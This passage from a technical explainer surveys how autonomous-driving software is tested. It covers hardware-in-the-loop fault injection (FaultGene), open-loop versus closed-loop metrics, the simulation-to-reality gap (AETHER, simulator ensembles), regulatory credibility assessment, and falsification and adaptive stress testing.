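| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, second room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

The pure simulation produced failures that did not happen in reality and missed others that did. Putting a real car in the loop did not help the end-to-end network on the harder course, which suggests that the problem was the artificial images rather than the simulated wheels. Mixed reality kept the real background and matched the real failure counts in all three cases. These counts are small and come from one model car indoors, so they do not establish how far simulated results carry over to full-size vehicles.

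A bench can also include a person. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a real automated shuttle bus that shares a virtual street with a human cyclist on a stationary bicycle. The bus's camera receives images of the cyclist's gestures, and the cyclist can see and respond to the bus without risk of a collision. The validation compared the bus's path on the bench with its path on a proving ground during three manoeuvres. This comparison checks the bus's motion, but not whether its perception software would recognise a cyclist's hand signal equally well on a real street.

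Scaled-down vehicles can also share a test with simulated traffic. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a design that combines CARLA scenarios with small physical robots, so a few real machines can drive among many virtual ones.

### Injecting faults into the car's computer: FaultGene

Hardware-in-the-loop benches are well suited to testing the effects of electronic faults. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used one in *FaultGene* to study lost camera frames and computing errors. Their bench runs the CARLA driving simulator on a workstation and the driving software on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer designed for robots and vehicles. Over an Ethernet cable, the Jetson receives three or six camera streams at ten frames a second and returns 100 control commands a second.

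The researchers tested two driving systems. In the modular system, a neural network detects objects in images from several cameras, a small network trained on nuPlan data plans the path, and a PID controller follows it. The end-to-end system is PilotNet, an early NVIDIA network that turns front-camera images into steering commands and can do little more than stay in a lane.

The bench can inject faults by delaying images until the perception software discards them, or by shifting the assumed position and angle of a camera. It can also flip bits in the registers of the main or graphics processor while the driving software is running, so that wrong values spread through later calculations. Simulated cameras are enough to study lost frames, but the effects of bit flips depend on how the software actually runs on the chip.

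Writing these tests by hand is slow because each one must combine a traffic situation with a fault that occurs at the right moment. FaultGene is a language model that takes an ordinary scenario and a description of the fault, and writes a new scenario as a short program for the simulator. To create training examples, the researchers ran the model's early attempts on the bench, compared them with hand-made tests, and had the model rewrite any attempts that crashed, changed the situation or showed no effect of the fault. They trained it on 600 corrected examples and evaluated it on 200 new combinations of scenario and fault.

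This training raised the share of generated tests that compiled and ran to the end from about 55% to about 89% for the modular system, and from about 53% to 85% for PilotNet.

The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the car completed its task when the bench dropped 1% or 10% of camera frames.

| System and task | Hand-made tests, 1% | Hand-made tests, 10% | FaultGene tests, 1% | FaultGene tests, 10% |
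|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.6 | 94.2 | 97.9 | 92.4 |
| Modular, sharp turn | 100 | 88.8 | 99.6 | 86.2 |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.1 | 54.6 | 94.8 | 62.3 |
| PilotNet, lane following | 100 | 90.3 | 100 | 88.5 |
| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.4 | 84.6 | 99.2 | 82.6 |

At ten frames a second, a 10% loss means one missing frame per second on average. That barely affected the modular system when it followed another vehicle, but it caused almost half of its overtaking attempts to fail. A single tolerance for lost frames would therefore be too strict for one manoeuvre or too loose for another. FaultGene ranked the manoeuvres in the same order as the hand-made tests, but it overestimated the success rate for overtaking by nearly eight percentage points at the highest loss rate.

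Yuan and Kurdahi also injected one, three or five bit flips at a time into each module of the modular system. The flips generally did the least damage in perception, more in planning and the most in control. The most sensitive module was the PID controller, the only one that is not learned. A plausible reason is that a wrong detection lasts only until the next frame, while a wrong brake command goes straight to the brakes. They did not run this experiment on PilotNet, so the results don't show how bit flips affect an end-to-end model.

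These percentages are not estimates of how often hardware faults cause accidents, because the researchers chose the faults and their severity, and trained FaultGene on tests they had corrected until the fault visibly affected the driving. Estimating an accident rate would also require data on how often such faults occur in service.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the bench's hardware costs less than $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. They also estimate that FaultGene cuts the time needed to prepare each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes, though they assumed both times rather than measuring them. A campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 types of fault would still take about 203 hours, down from 440, because each run takes 12 minutes including set-up. At that speed, a million approaches to a pedestrian would take nearly 23 years on one bench. Hardware-in-the-loop testing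 is therefore better for finding out how a fault spreads than for proving that failures are rare.

### The evidence on open-loop and closed-loop tests

Scores on recorded drives are a poor guide to how well a system drives. Codevilla and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that vision-based models' results on recordings may not explain how well they drive, according to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026). Ul Haq and colleagues' experiments on steering networks, described earlier, showed the same for safety violations. In 2023, Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a planner's average distance from the human driver's path and the quality of its closed-loop driving. That year, the top planner in the nuPlan competition's open-loop ranking did poorly in closed loop.

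Part of the problem was measuring error as distance from the human's path, because that distance may barely increase when a small deviation ends in a collision. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* also found distance error to be a weak predictor for seven newer models, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and closed-loop score. A perfect predictor would give −1, and with only seven models, −0.36 could easily be due to chance.

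Instead of measuring a planned path's distance from the human driver's path, NAVSIM simulates the plan and checks for progress, collisions and leaving the road. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that its score matched closed-loop results better than nuPlan's older open-loop score did. The match was closer still when the closed-loop runs lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, probably because errors had less time to build up.

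The correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive also depends on what the NAVSIM score includes. Across those eight models, the progress part of the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, while the collision part had a correlation of 0.45. Nearly all the models avoided collisions in at least 98% of the recorded scenes, so their collision scores differed little. Two models with almost equal NAVSIM scores, 92.0 and 91.6, scored 89 and 67 in closed loop. Repeating a closed-loop test with a different random seed typically changes a model's score by about 5 points, so chance alone would not explain the 22-point gap.

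In Gao and colleagues' results, open-loop scores were a much poorer guide to performance in AlpaSim. A run there scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise, it scores up to 1, depending on progress. DrivoR, a model that chooses among candidate paths, had the best NAVSIM score in their comparison, at 93.7 out of 100, but it scored zero in 217 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes. In 140 of those, it had left the road or its route. The researchers' own model and AutoVLA scored 88.5 and 89.5 on NAVSIM, but 0.907 and 0.185 in AlpaSim.

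For the six models with both scores, the rank correlation is −0.6. The two models that did best in AlpaSim had trained there, on situations their own driving had produced, while the others were new to the simulator. This closed-loop training probably taught them to recover from their own errors, which NAVSIM's original test does not measure because it always starts from a human driver's position. Three of the other models (DrivoR, WA-JEPA and AutoVLA) came in the same order on both tests, so the negative correlation does not mean that a good open-loop score is a bad sign.

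*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to measure some of that skill without a full simulation. NAVSIM's second version is based on this method. First, the model plans four seconds of driving from a real recorded scene, and a simple simulation calculates where the car would end up. The model then plans again from several images that the researchers rendered beforehand with Gaussian splatting. The images show the view from positions around the human driver's location after the same four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side.

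The images closest to where the model's first plan ended count most. An image taken d metres from that point has a weight of exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where σ² is 0.1, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the plan ended 0.1 metres from one image's position and 0.4 metres from another's. The weights are 0.95 and 0.45, or 68% and 32% after scaling. If the model drives perfectly from the nearer position, scoring 1, but crashes from the other, scoring 0, its second-stage score is 0.68. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores, so a first-stage score of 0.9 would give a final score of 0.61.

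The researchers compared this score with eight-second closed-loop runs for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the best one-stage test. Each scenario took about 13 runs of the planner instead of 80. Planners can also process different images at the same time, whereas each step of a simulation depends on the one before. However, preparing a scene takes an hour or two of processing.

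However, all 83 planners received the true positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the correlation shows that the method captures planning errors but not whether it captures perception errors. Cao and colleagues tested the rendered images separately, using a camera-based model trained only on real images. Its planning score was 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views, but 44.2 on views from displaced positions. The unfamiliar positions therefore lowered the score far more than the rendering did. The researchers do not claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

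Closed-loop results can also be misleading because, as Guan and colleagues point out, they depend on the controller, the simulated vehicle's dynamics and chance events. The spinning car in AlpaSim is an example. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting at least one score based on real recordings along with one from a closed-loop test with reactive traffic.

### When an open-loop test is the right choice

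Open-loop tests take few resources, are exactly repeatable, and can use real sensor data with no rendering errors. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends them for measuring how well a model matches recorded paths or human preferences, but treats the scores only as supporting evidence. Open-loop tests can also help discard weak candidates before closed-loop testing, which takes more resources, and check that a new version still handles a recorded scene that an older one got wrong.

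Open-loop metrics work better for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different designs. In the 2025 paper *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Waymo researchers found that within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as training data and computing power increased. The relationship did not hold across different designs.

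An open-loop test can even be the most faithful option before the car's actions have changed what it sees. The detector in the braking example must find a pedestrian while the car covers the stretch from 45 to 31.25 metres away. The car keeps moving at 15 metres per second until the detector does so, and a recording made at that speed therefore shows very nearly the images the car would receive, including any long run in which the detector misses the pedestrian. Recordings of human driving may not hold that speed, because a driver who noticed the pedestrian would probably have slowed down early. A test driver can avoid that problem by holding a steady speed towards a dummy on a closed track. Once the detector has triggered the brakes, the recording no longer matches what the car would see, so the rest of the test has to run in closed loop.

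## Checking that a simulated result would hold in reality

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what would happen in the same test in the real world. It can give a tester false confidence, when the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, or a false alarm, when the system fails in simulation but would pass in reality.

In the braking example, the simulated car detects a pedestrian 31.25 metres ahead, brakes at 6 m/s², and stops exactly the required 5 metres away. If the real car manages only 5 m/s² on a damp road, its braking distance grows from 18.75 to 22.5 metres and it stops 1.25 metres from the pedestrian, failing a test it passed in simulation. A generative world model might also draw a pedestrian too faintly, which could cause a false alarm, a simulated failure that would not happen in reality.

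False confidence is the more dangerous error because it can put an unsafe car on the road. False alarms waste engineering time and can do harm if engineers retrain a good detector to suit the simulator's images.

Most research tries to reduce the gap between simulation and reality rather than find out how it affects test results. In their October 2026 mapping of the field, Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Of the 235 studies, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, while 56 only measure it. They sorted the measurements into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measurements from at least two families, and three use all four.

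Even those 61 do not necessarily show which discrepancies matter. A study could report that simulated images differ from real ones and that the simulated car crashes more often, without establishing that the images caused the crashes. To establish that, a tester has to trace the effect of the discrepancy from the sensor data to the car's behaviour, and then to the test result. More realistic images may not change the car's behaviour, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car is already close to its braking limit.

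### Images that look real to people

A rendered street and a photograph of a real one can look alike to a person but produce different detections from a neural network. The network responds to patterns of pixel values, including fine texture and noise that people hardly notice.

*AETHER*, a November 2026 paper from Tongji University, describes a testbed that rebuilds recorded drives with Gaussian splatting, then passes each rendered image through a restoration network that repairs blur and holes. Restoration cut the Fréchet inception distance between the rendered images and real ones from 47.2 to 16.9. This common score for realism compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike.

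The researchers then ran the detectors inside two end-to-end driving models, UniAD and VAD, on real and rendered images of 17 scenes. The table gives average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds into one number between 0 and 1. The values are low partly because the ground truth includes hidden objects.

| Images | UniAD, vehicles | UniAD, pedestrians | VAD, vehicles | VAD, pedestrians |
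|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.415 | 0.345 | 0.206 | 0.198 |
| Rendered, not restored | 0.389 | 0.137 | 0.169 | 0.045 |
| Rendered and restored | 0.392 | 0.137 | 0.218 | 0.121 |
| Restored, 3 metres to the side | 0.370 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.106 |

Restoration improved VAD's detections considerably but barely changed UniAD's, although both received the same, more realistic images. The type of object matters even more. UniAD detects vehicles nearly as well on restored images as on real ones, but its score for pedestrians is 60% lower. These images might be good enough for testing how UniAD follows other cars, but a pedestrian-braking test that used them could produce many false alarms.

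### A checking procedure

Four comparisons lead from the simulator's own noise to the verdict:

1. Repeat the same simulated run to measure how much its result varies.
2. Give the learned component real and simulated versions of the same scene and compare its outputs.
3. Let the whole system drive the same scenario in simulation and in reality, and compare its paths, speeds and braking.
4. Compare the pass and fail verdicts.

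**Simulator noise.** A simulator can give different results when it repeats a scenario with the same random seed, even though in theory the results should be identical. Physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run in parallel can all introduce differences, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). Software engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing has changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky.

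Other experiments have found much less noise. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. The researchers discarded these tests, which may be reasonable when building a dataset but is risky in a safety test. If a scenario's verdict changes from run to run, the car may be close to failing it even when it passes.

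A few repetitions can miss flakiness. If a scenario fails on 30% of runs, five runs have an 83% chance of including both a pass and a failure. If it fails on 10% of runs, the chance is only 41%. Recording each run's robustness value as well as its verdict helps, because a car that stops anywhere between 4.8 and 5.6 metres from the pedestrian is near the limit even if five runs happen to pass.

The log should also show what the simulator actually did. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene, so a run could pass because the pedestrian never appeared.

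The variation between identical runs is the baseline for judging every later comparison. Rerunning AETHER without any changes altered the collision outcome in roughly 5 to 10% of episodes. Removing the restoration network altered it in 10% of episodes for UniAD and 15% for TransFuser, another driving model, which is not far above the noise. Replacing the traffic with a few simple vehicles altered about half of the outcomes, far more than noise would explain. Repeating runs does not remove systematic error, however. If the simulated brakes are too strong, a thousand runs will make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong.

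To compare a component's outputs in simulation and reality, the tester needs a simulated copy of a real scene, seen from the same position, and must first check that the copy is accurate. In their 2025 experiments with a model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how well virtual obstacles lined up with real ones in the camera image. They divided the area shared by the two outlines by the total area the outlines covered, so a perfect match would score 1. A single obstacle 1.2 metres ahead scored 0.90, but a pair of obstacles 1.6 metres ahead scored 0.29. If a detector reports different positions for the real and simulated versions of such a pair, the test setup may have caused the difference.

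The tester can then compare boxes, or planned paths if the model has no separate detector. On 20 AETHER scenes, UniAD's detection score fell from 0.415 on real images to 0.221 on restored ones, but the share of its planned positions that overlapped a real object rose only from 7.8% to 8.5%. That share may have risen so little because many of the missed objects were nowhere near the car's path. The test was open-loop, so it could not show whether small changes in the plans would build up.

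The model-car experiments show why this comparison needs to cover the whole system's behaviour. Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one. The radius of its left turns was also 45% smaller. An engineer might reasonably have blamed these errors for the modular system's misleading results on the harder course, where it passed all eight simulated runs but failed four of eight real ones.

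The researchers tested that explanation by giving the planner the true obstacle positions. All eight real runs and all eight simulated runs then succeeded, and the typical gap between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The controller presumably corrected most of the motion errors as the car drove, but nothing corrected the late obstacle detections that the simulation failed to reproduce. This system's perception module grouped depth points with a fixed rule instead of a learned model, so the result illustrates the method rather than a weakness of neural networks.

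Equal failure counts are not enough to show that a simulated result would hold in reality, because the failures may have different causes. On the same course, the modular system failed two of eight runs with the real car in a virtual scene. In one it hit a different obstacle than in reality, and in the other it left the lane in a different place. In mixed reality, it failed four of eight runs and hit the same obstacle as in the real runs.

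Small samples also limit what we can conclude from the verdicts. The end-to-end network failed five of five simulated runs and none of five real ones. If its true failure rate were the same in both, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 comparisons. The modular system's split of none of eight against four of eight would occur about once in 13, which is weak evidence by itself.

With more scenarios, the tester can fill in a table like this one, which uses invented results for 100 scenarios run both in a simulator and on a track.

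| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passes | 80 | 4 |
| Simulated car fails | 8 | 8 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 88 of 100 scenarios, but a simulator that passed every run would agree just as often. The separate error rates are more informative. The simulator missed four of the 12 real failures, and half of the 16 failures it reported were false alarms. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the full table and separating routine scenarios from those near the pass limit, where the verdicts are most likely to differ.

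### How far AETHER's images and traffic hold up

A reconstructed scene gets worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so a crash there may be due to bad images. *AETHER* handles this by calculating a fidelity radius, the distance from the recorded path within which a driving model's own detector still works nearly as well as on the path. For a sideways distance d, the researchers calculate:

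retention(d) = detection score at distance d / detection score on the recorded path

The radius is the largest distance up to which retention stays at or above 0.9. VAD's average score for vehicles and pedestrians was 0.170 on the path, 0.171 at 1 metre, 0.163 at 2 metres and 0.149 at 3 metres. Its retention at 1, 2 and 3 metres was therefore 1.01, 0.96 and 0.88, which gives a radius of 2 metres. UniAD's retention was at least 0.94 out to 3 metres, so its radius is 3 metres.

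The testbed marks each simulation step as trusted if the car is within this radius and pointing within 10 degrees of the recorded direction. Across all episodes, 78% of steps were trusted, and most of the others failed on direction rather than distance. With reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened in a trusted step. The researchers attribute those collisions to the driving model and report the rest separately.

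The retention formula does not fully support the label "trusted", because both of its scores come from rendered images. It therefore leaves out whatever the detector lost when rendering replaced the real camera. At 3 metres, UniAD's average score was 0.242, which is 91% of its score on rendered images from the recorded path but only 64% of its score on real images (0.380).

The radius also accounts only for detection. When UniAD started 3 metres off the path, its driving score was about half its usual value, even though its detections had held up. The model may be poor at recovering from that position, or the images may have disturbed something the flag does not measure, such as its map of the road. The researchers used UniAD's radius for the other two models, TransFuser and GaussianFusion, because neither had readable detector output. Tightening the limit on direction from 10 to 5 degrees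 cut the trusted share of TransFuser's at-fault collisions from 79% to 58%, so the choice of that limit matters too.

The other part of the experiment compared replayed traffic with reactive traffic. The researchers ran the four models in 55 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, with three slightly different starts per scene and up to 12 seconds per episode. They ran each episode once with each kind of traffic. A reactive vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes, and later catches up with its recorded timetable. The testbed also adds vehicles where traffic thins out.

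Under replay, between 39% and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the model. Most of these collisions were blameless, mainly the rear-end collisions described earlier. Across 656 pairs, reactive traffic cut the number of episodes with blameless collisions from 195 to 9. A developer who investigated every collision under replay would have spent most of their time on crashes caused by the test itself.

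Episodes with at-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, or about 4 more per 100 episodes (95% confidence interval, 2 fewer to 10 more). The paper's abstract states that replay undercounts collisions caused by the tested car. This may be true, since the rise appeared for all four models, but the interval includes zero, so chance could also explain the rise.

AETHER does not test whether its reactive traffic behaves like real traffic. The simulated vehicles never change lanes, and pedestrians in this experiment still followed their recorded movements. The testbed does not model traffic lights or weather. AETHER can separate some simulation errors from driving errors, but no real car drove the same scenarios, so it provides no table comparing simulated and real verdicts.

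### When simulators disagree

Real test runs are expensive, so some researchers check simulated results in a second simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) had a lane-keeping network drive the same 70-metre, three-curve road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. The difference must have come from the simulators' images, physics or timing.

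The researchers then compared ways of searching for failures in three lane-keeping systems. When the search used one simulator, only 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the others. The figure was 65% for an earlier method, which runs a separate search in each of two simulators and merges the results. It was 70% for the researchers' own method, MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which the system fails in both.

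More than half of the failures found in a single simulator were therefore specific to it, at least for these systems. An engineer can use a second simulator to decide which failures to investigate first. But Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that simulators can agree with each other without matching reality, because they can share the same mistake. If both draw pedestrians with unnaturally sharp outlines, a detector may find every pedestrian in both and still miss people on a real street.

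Requiring two simulators to agree on a failure also reduces false alarms but risks more false confidence. If only one simulator reproduces a real braking delay, a rule that keeps only shared failures would discard the correct result. A failure that appears in just one simulator is still worth checking on a track if it would be severe.

### What a credibility assessment asks for

Before accepting simulated results as evidence, a regulator needs to know whether the simulation is good enough for the claim it supports, which is what a credibility assessment is meant to establish. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops vehicle regulations used in many countries, covers this in its NATM guidelines on assessing automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulation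 beyond the scenarios compared.

For the braking car, the manufacturer might drive towards a dummy in daylight at 10 and 15 metres per second and show that the simulated stopping distances match the measured ones. The manufacturer would need a further argument about the brakes and tyres to use the same simulator for 20 metres per second. To use it for night driving, they would need new evidence about the camera images and the detector, however well the stopping distances matched by day.

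The virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, also combines checks of the simulation model with physical tests. It allows idealised perception, so the simulated car can receive better information about its surroundings than real sensors would provide. A good result can therefore show how the car responds to a known obstacle, but not whether its detector would find that obstacle in fog.

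The evidence needed also depends on the decision it will support. A simulator that makes every car stop a metre too early could still rank two braking systems correctly, but it could give the wrong result for a car near the 5-metre limit. Lambertenghi and colleagues list open questions for assessors: how many physical comparisons are enough, how far the results extend beyond them, and how to treat the remaining uncertainty. Retraining a detector or updating a simulator can also invalidate an earlier comparison.

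One suggestion is to leave a verdict unresolved if a plausible simulation error could reverse it. Suppose track tests show that simulated stopping distances are accurate to within 1 metre. A simulated car that stops 8 metres from a pedestrian passes, and one that stops 3 metres away fails. If the car stops 5.4 metres away, a 1-metre error could put it on either side of the minimum allowed distance, so that scenario should be among the first tested on the track.

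## Searching for situations where a component's error causes a failure

Even when a simulator closely matches track tests, testers must still choose which scenarios to run. A scenario with six settings and ten possible values for each has a million combinations, and most of them are uneventful. In falsification, a program searches these combinations for one that makes the system violate its requirement.

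### Falsification as an optimisation problem

The search repeats four steps:

1. Choose values for the scenario's settings, such as the car's speed and the height of the sun.
2. Run the whole system in the simulator.
3. Compute the robustness value, the margin by which the run met or missed the requirement.
4. Choose new settings that seem likely to lower this value, and stop once it is negative.

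In the three braking runs described earlier, the robustness value fell from 5 to 2 and then to −1 as detection came later. Suppose the delays came from lowering the sun from 40 degrees above the horizon to 20 and then 10. The first two runs both passed, but the drop in robustness between them is a reason to try a lower sun next.

A learned detector often provides no such slope. If it misses pedestrians only when they wear one shade of grey, every other shade gives a value of 5, so the values don't guide the search towards the failure. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) add that a search can get stuck where every small change makes the value worse, and that quantities with large numerical values can dominate the result. The table draws on their survey to compare four ways of choosing the next run.

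| Method | How it chooses the next run | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ignores earlier results | Only a simulator that can run a scenario | Rare failures |
| Evolutionary search | Combines and alters the runs with the lowest values | Many runs, and a value that falls as danger grows | No guarantee of finding the lowest value |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to past runs and picks the most promising point | Few runs, so it suits slow or noisy simulators | Many settings or many past runs |
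| Reinforcement learning | Learns how other road users should act at each moment | A simulator it can advance step by step, and usually observe | Training takes many runs and is easily upset |

If one scenario in a thousand fails, 200 random runs have only an 18% chance of including a failure. But random sampling is simple, and it can find failures in scenarios that a guided search would never try.

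Some settings, such as a car's colour, have no values in between, so a search cannot move gradually along them. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) handles these settings with a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every pair of values for any two settings. The simulated street had parked cars, a car waiting at a crossing, and a pedestrian who walked into the road and turned back. Its 16 settings had about 31 billion combinations, even with the continuous settings reduced to four values each, but 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs.

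The search then started from the most promising of these tests and adjusted the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of two cars. It used simulated annealing, which tries random changes and sometimes accepts one that makes the value worse, so that it doesn't get stuck where every small change is worse. In one of the 47 tests, the neural network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the tested car steered around it. The search kept the colours and car models the same and found starting positions and a pedestrian speed at which failing to detect the white car led to a rear-end collision.

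Tuncali and colleagues looked for values close to zero, which meant near misses and very slow collisions. Over 20 trials of 200 runs each, the combined method came closer to zero on average than either random sampling alone or a covering array followed by random sampling. Their car had a camera but no radar or lidar, so a missed detection was more likely to matter than in most real vehicles.

The same kind of search can target perception directly. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives an example requirement that the perception system correctly classify a road user within one second of the road user becoming visible to the lidar. A tester can search for violations of this requirement and then check which ones also lead to a collision.

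### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure. It usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that lead to a high reward. The program controls the car's surroundings, and it receives a higher reward for causing a collision through ordinary behaviour than through strange behaviour.

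The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes its use on a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The tests revealed several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. A variant compares a new system with an older one, which would also suit a developer who has just retrained a detector.

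Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. At every time step, the program chose six numbers for each pedestrian: acceleration in two directions, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, also in two directions. The reward had three parts:

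- At each step before a collision: −log(1 + M), where M measures how far the chosen numbers are from their expected values.
- On reaching a collision: 0.
- At the end of a run without a collision: −10,000, minus another 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

Suppose a pedestrian behaves fairly normally for 50 steps, with M equal to 1 at each step, and the car hits them. The total reward is about −35. If the collision requires erratic movements, with M equal to 9 at each step, the total is about −115. A run that ends with the pedestrian 2 metres from the car receives a penalty of 12,000, so the program first learns to cause a collision and then learns to cause one with more ordinary movements.

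Koren and colleagues found collisions both with a neural network trained in this way and with an older method that searches a tree of possible actions. The network found more likely collisions in fewer simulator steps. Collisions were easy to cause because the car ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road, so it could react too late to a person moving quickly from the kerb. The car's rule-based driving software contained no learned component, and the sensor errors were simple noise, with no separate setting for a detector that loses a pedestrian altogether.

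Which failure the search reports as most likely also depends on the model of normal behaviour. In the model used here, pedestrians hold their course on average, although Koren and colleagues note that real behaviour could depend on a person's attention or on where the car is. If the model makes running children too rare, the search may report an odd combination of sensor errors as the most likely failure and rank a running child far below it.

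Reinforcement learning does not always justify the extra effort. In 2023, the developers of MORLOT, a tester that uses reinforcement learning, reported that it beat random sampling at making the TransFuser driving model violate requirements in CARLA. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) and found no significant difference. The original comparison had used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT but only calculated distances for random sampling. Those distances often stayed just above zero when cars touched, so collisions were missed. With the sensors on, random sampling's average on the straight route rose from 1.7 violations per four-hour search to 6.2, compared with 6.15 for MORLOT.

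MORLOT learned little because it kept a table of situations it had seen, each described by 19 exact numbers, and almost never met the same situation twice. Giamattei and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and gave it the single goal of making TransFuser hit the car in front. Their version caused about twice as many collisions as random sampling on two routes but fewer on the third, a left turn. The reward grew as the two cars got closer, and on that route the program learned to keep the front car near TransFuser without causing a collision. A tester should therefore check that higher rewards go with more failures, and compare any new search with random sampling, counting failures the same way for both.

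### Searching only where the classifier's answer matters

All these searches treat the system as a whole. If the aim is to find failures caused by a learned component, they waste many runs on situations where the car would crash even with perfect perception, or would stop safely even if perception failed. Dreossi and colleagues remove both kinds of situation before examining any images. They call their method compositional because it analyses the learned component and the rest of the system separately, then combines the results.

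In their emergency-braking model, a car approaches a stationary car. Within 30 metres, radar measures the distance exactly. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a neural network that detects whether an image contains a car. If the network detects one, the system can go into warning mode before the radar has found anything. The distance to the stationary car must always stay above zero. The inputs are a starting speed of up to 40 miles per hour, a starting distance of up to 60 metres, and the camera image.

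The procedure has five steps:

1. Replace the network with a perfect classifier and run the model over many combinations of speed and distance. Record which ones pass.
2. Replace it with a classifier that is always wrong, and record the results again.
3. Keep the combinations that pass with the perfect classifier but fail with the always-wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call this the region of uncertainty.
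4. Search for images the real network misclassifies, but only at distances within that region.
5. Run the full model with the real network on those images to see whether it crashes.

The first three steps need no images, so the simulations take little computation. For the fourth, the researchers pasted a car into a picture of a desert road and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the picture's brightness, rather than searching through individual pixels. They tested 1,000 evenly spread combinations and interpolated between the results to map where the network was likely to fail. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the map wrongly predicted the network's result on about 9% of 300 further images. The map showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but usually recognised those in either lane.

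The table shows what happened when they ran the full model on selected cases.

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Image | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | Misclassified | −24.60 |
| 27 | 45 | Misclassified | −23.86 |
| 27 | 45 | Car moved sideways, classified correctly | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | Misclassified | −24.38 |
| 31 | 56 | Car moved sideways, classified correctly | 12.41 |
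| 28 | 50 | Benign misclassification | 9.93 |

The two runs at 27 miles per hour used the same distance and were nearly identical except for the other car's sideways position in the picture. Changing that position turned a crash into a safe stop, which is much stronger evidence against the network than a crash alone. In the run at 28 miles per hour, the car stopped safely despite the misclassification, which shows why the fifth step is necessary. Two other candidates, at 24 miles per hour from 35 metres and at 25 miles per hour from 45 metres, were also safe.

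Some errors cannot affect whether the system fails. The researchers found that Inception-v3, another network, misclassified an isolated image among many it classified correctly. The image showed a car 4.88 metres away, well inside the radar's range, where the system does not use the camera. Starting from that distance, the modelled vehicle crashed at any speed from 4 to 40 miles per hour, whether or not the network recognised the car. Retraining the network on that image would not have prevented any of these crashes.

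The method's second step has a weakness, because an always-wrong classifier may not be the worst possible one. A detector that keeps losing and finding an object can disrupt a planner more than one that makes a steady error, and the Volkswagen tests described earlier suggest that this happens in practice. If flickering detections can cause a crash at a speed and distance where a steady error cannot, the region of uncertainty will leave out that combination.

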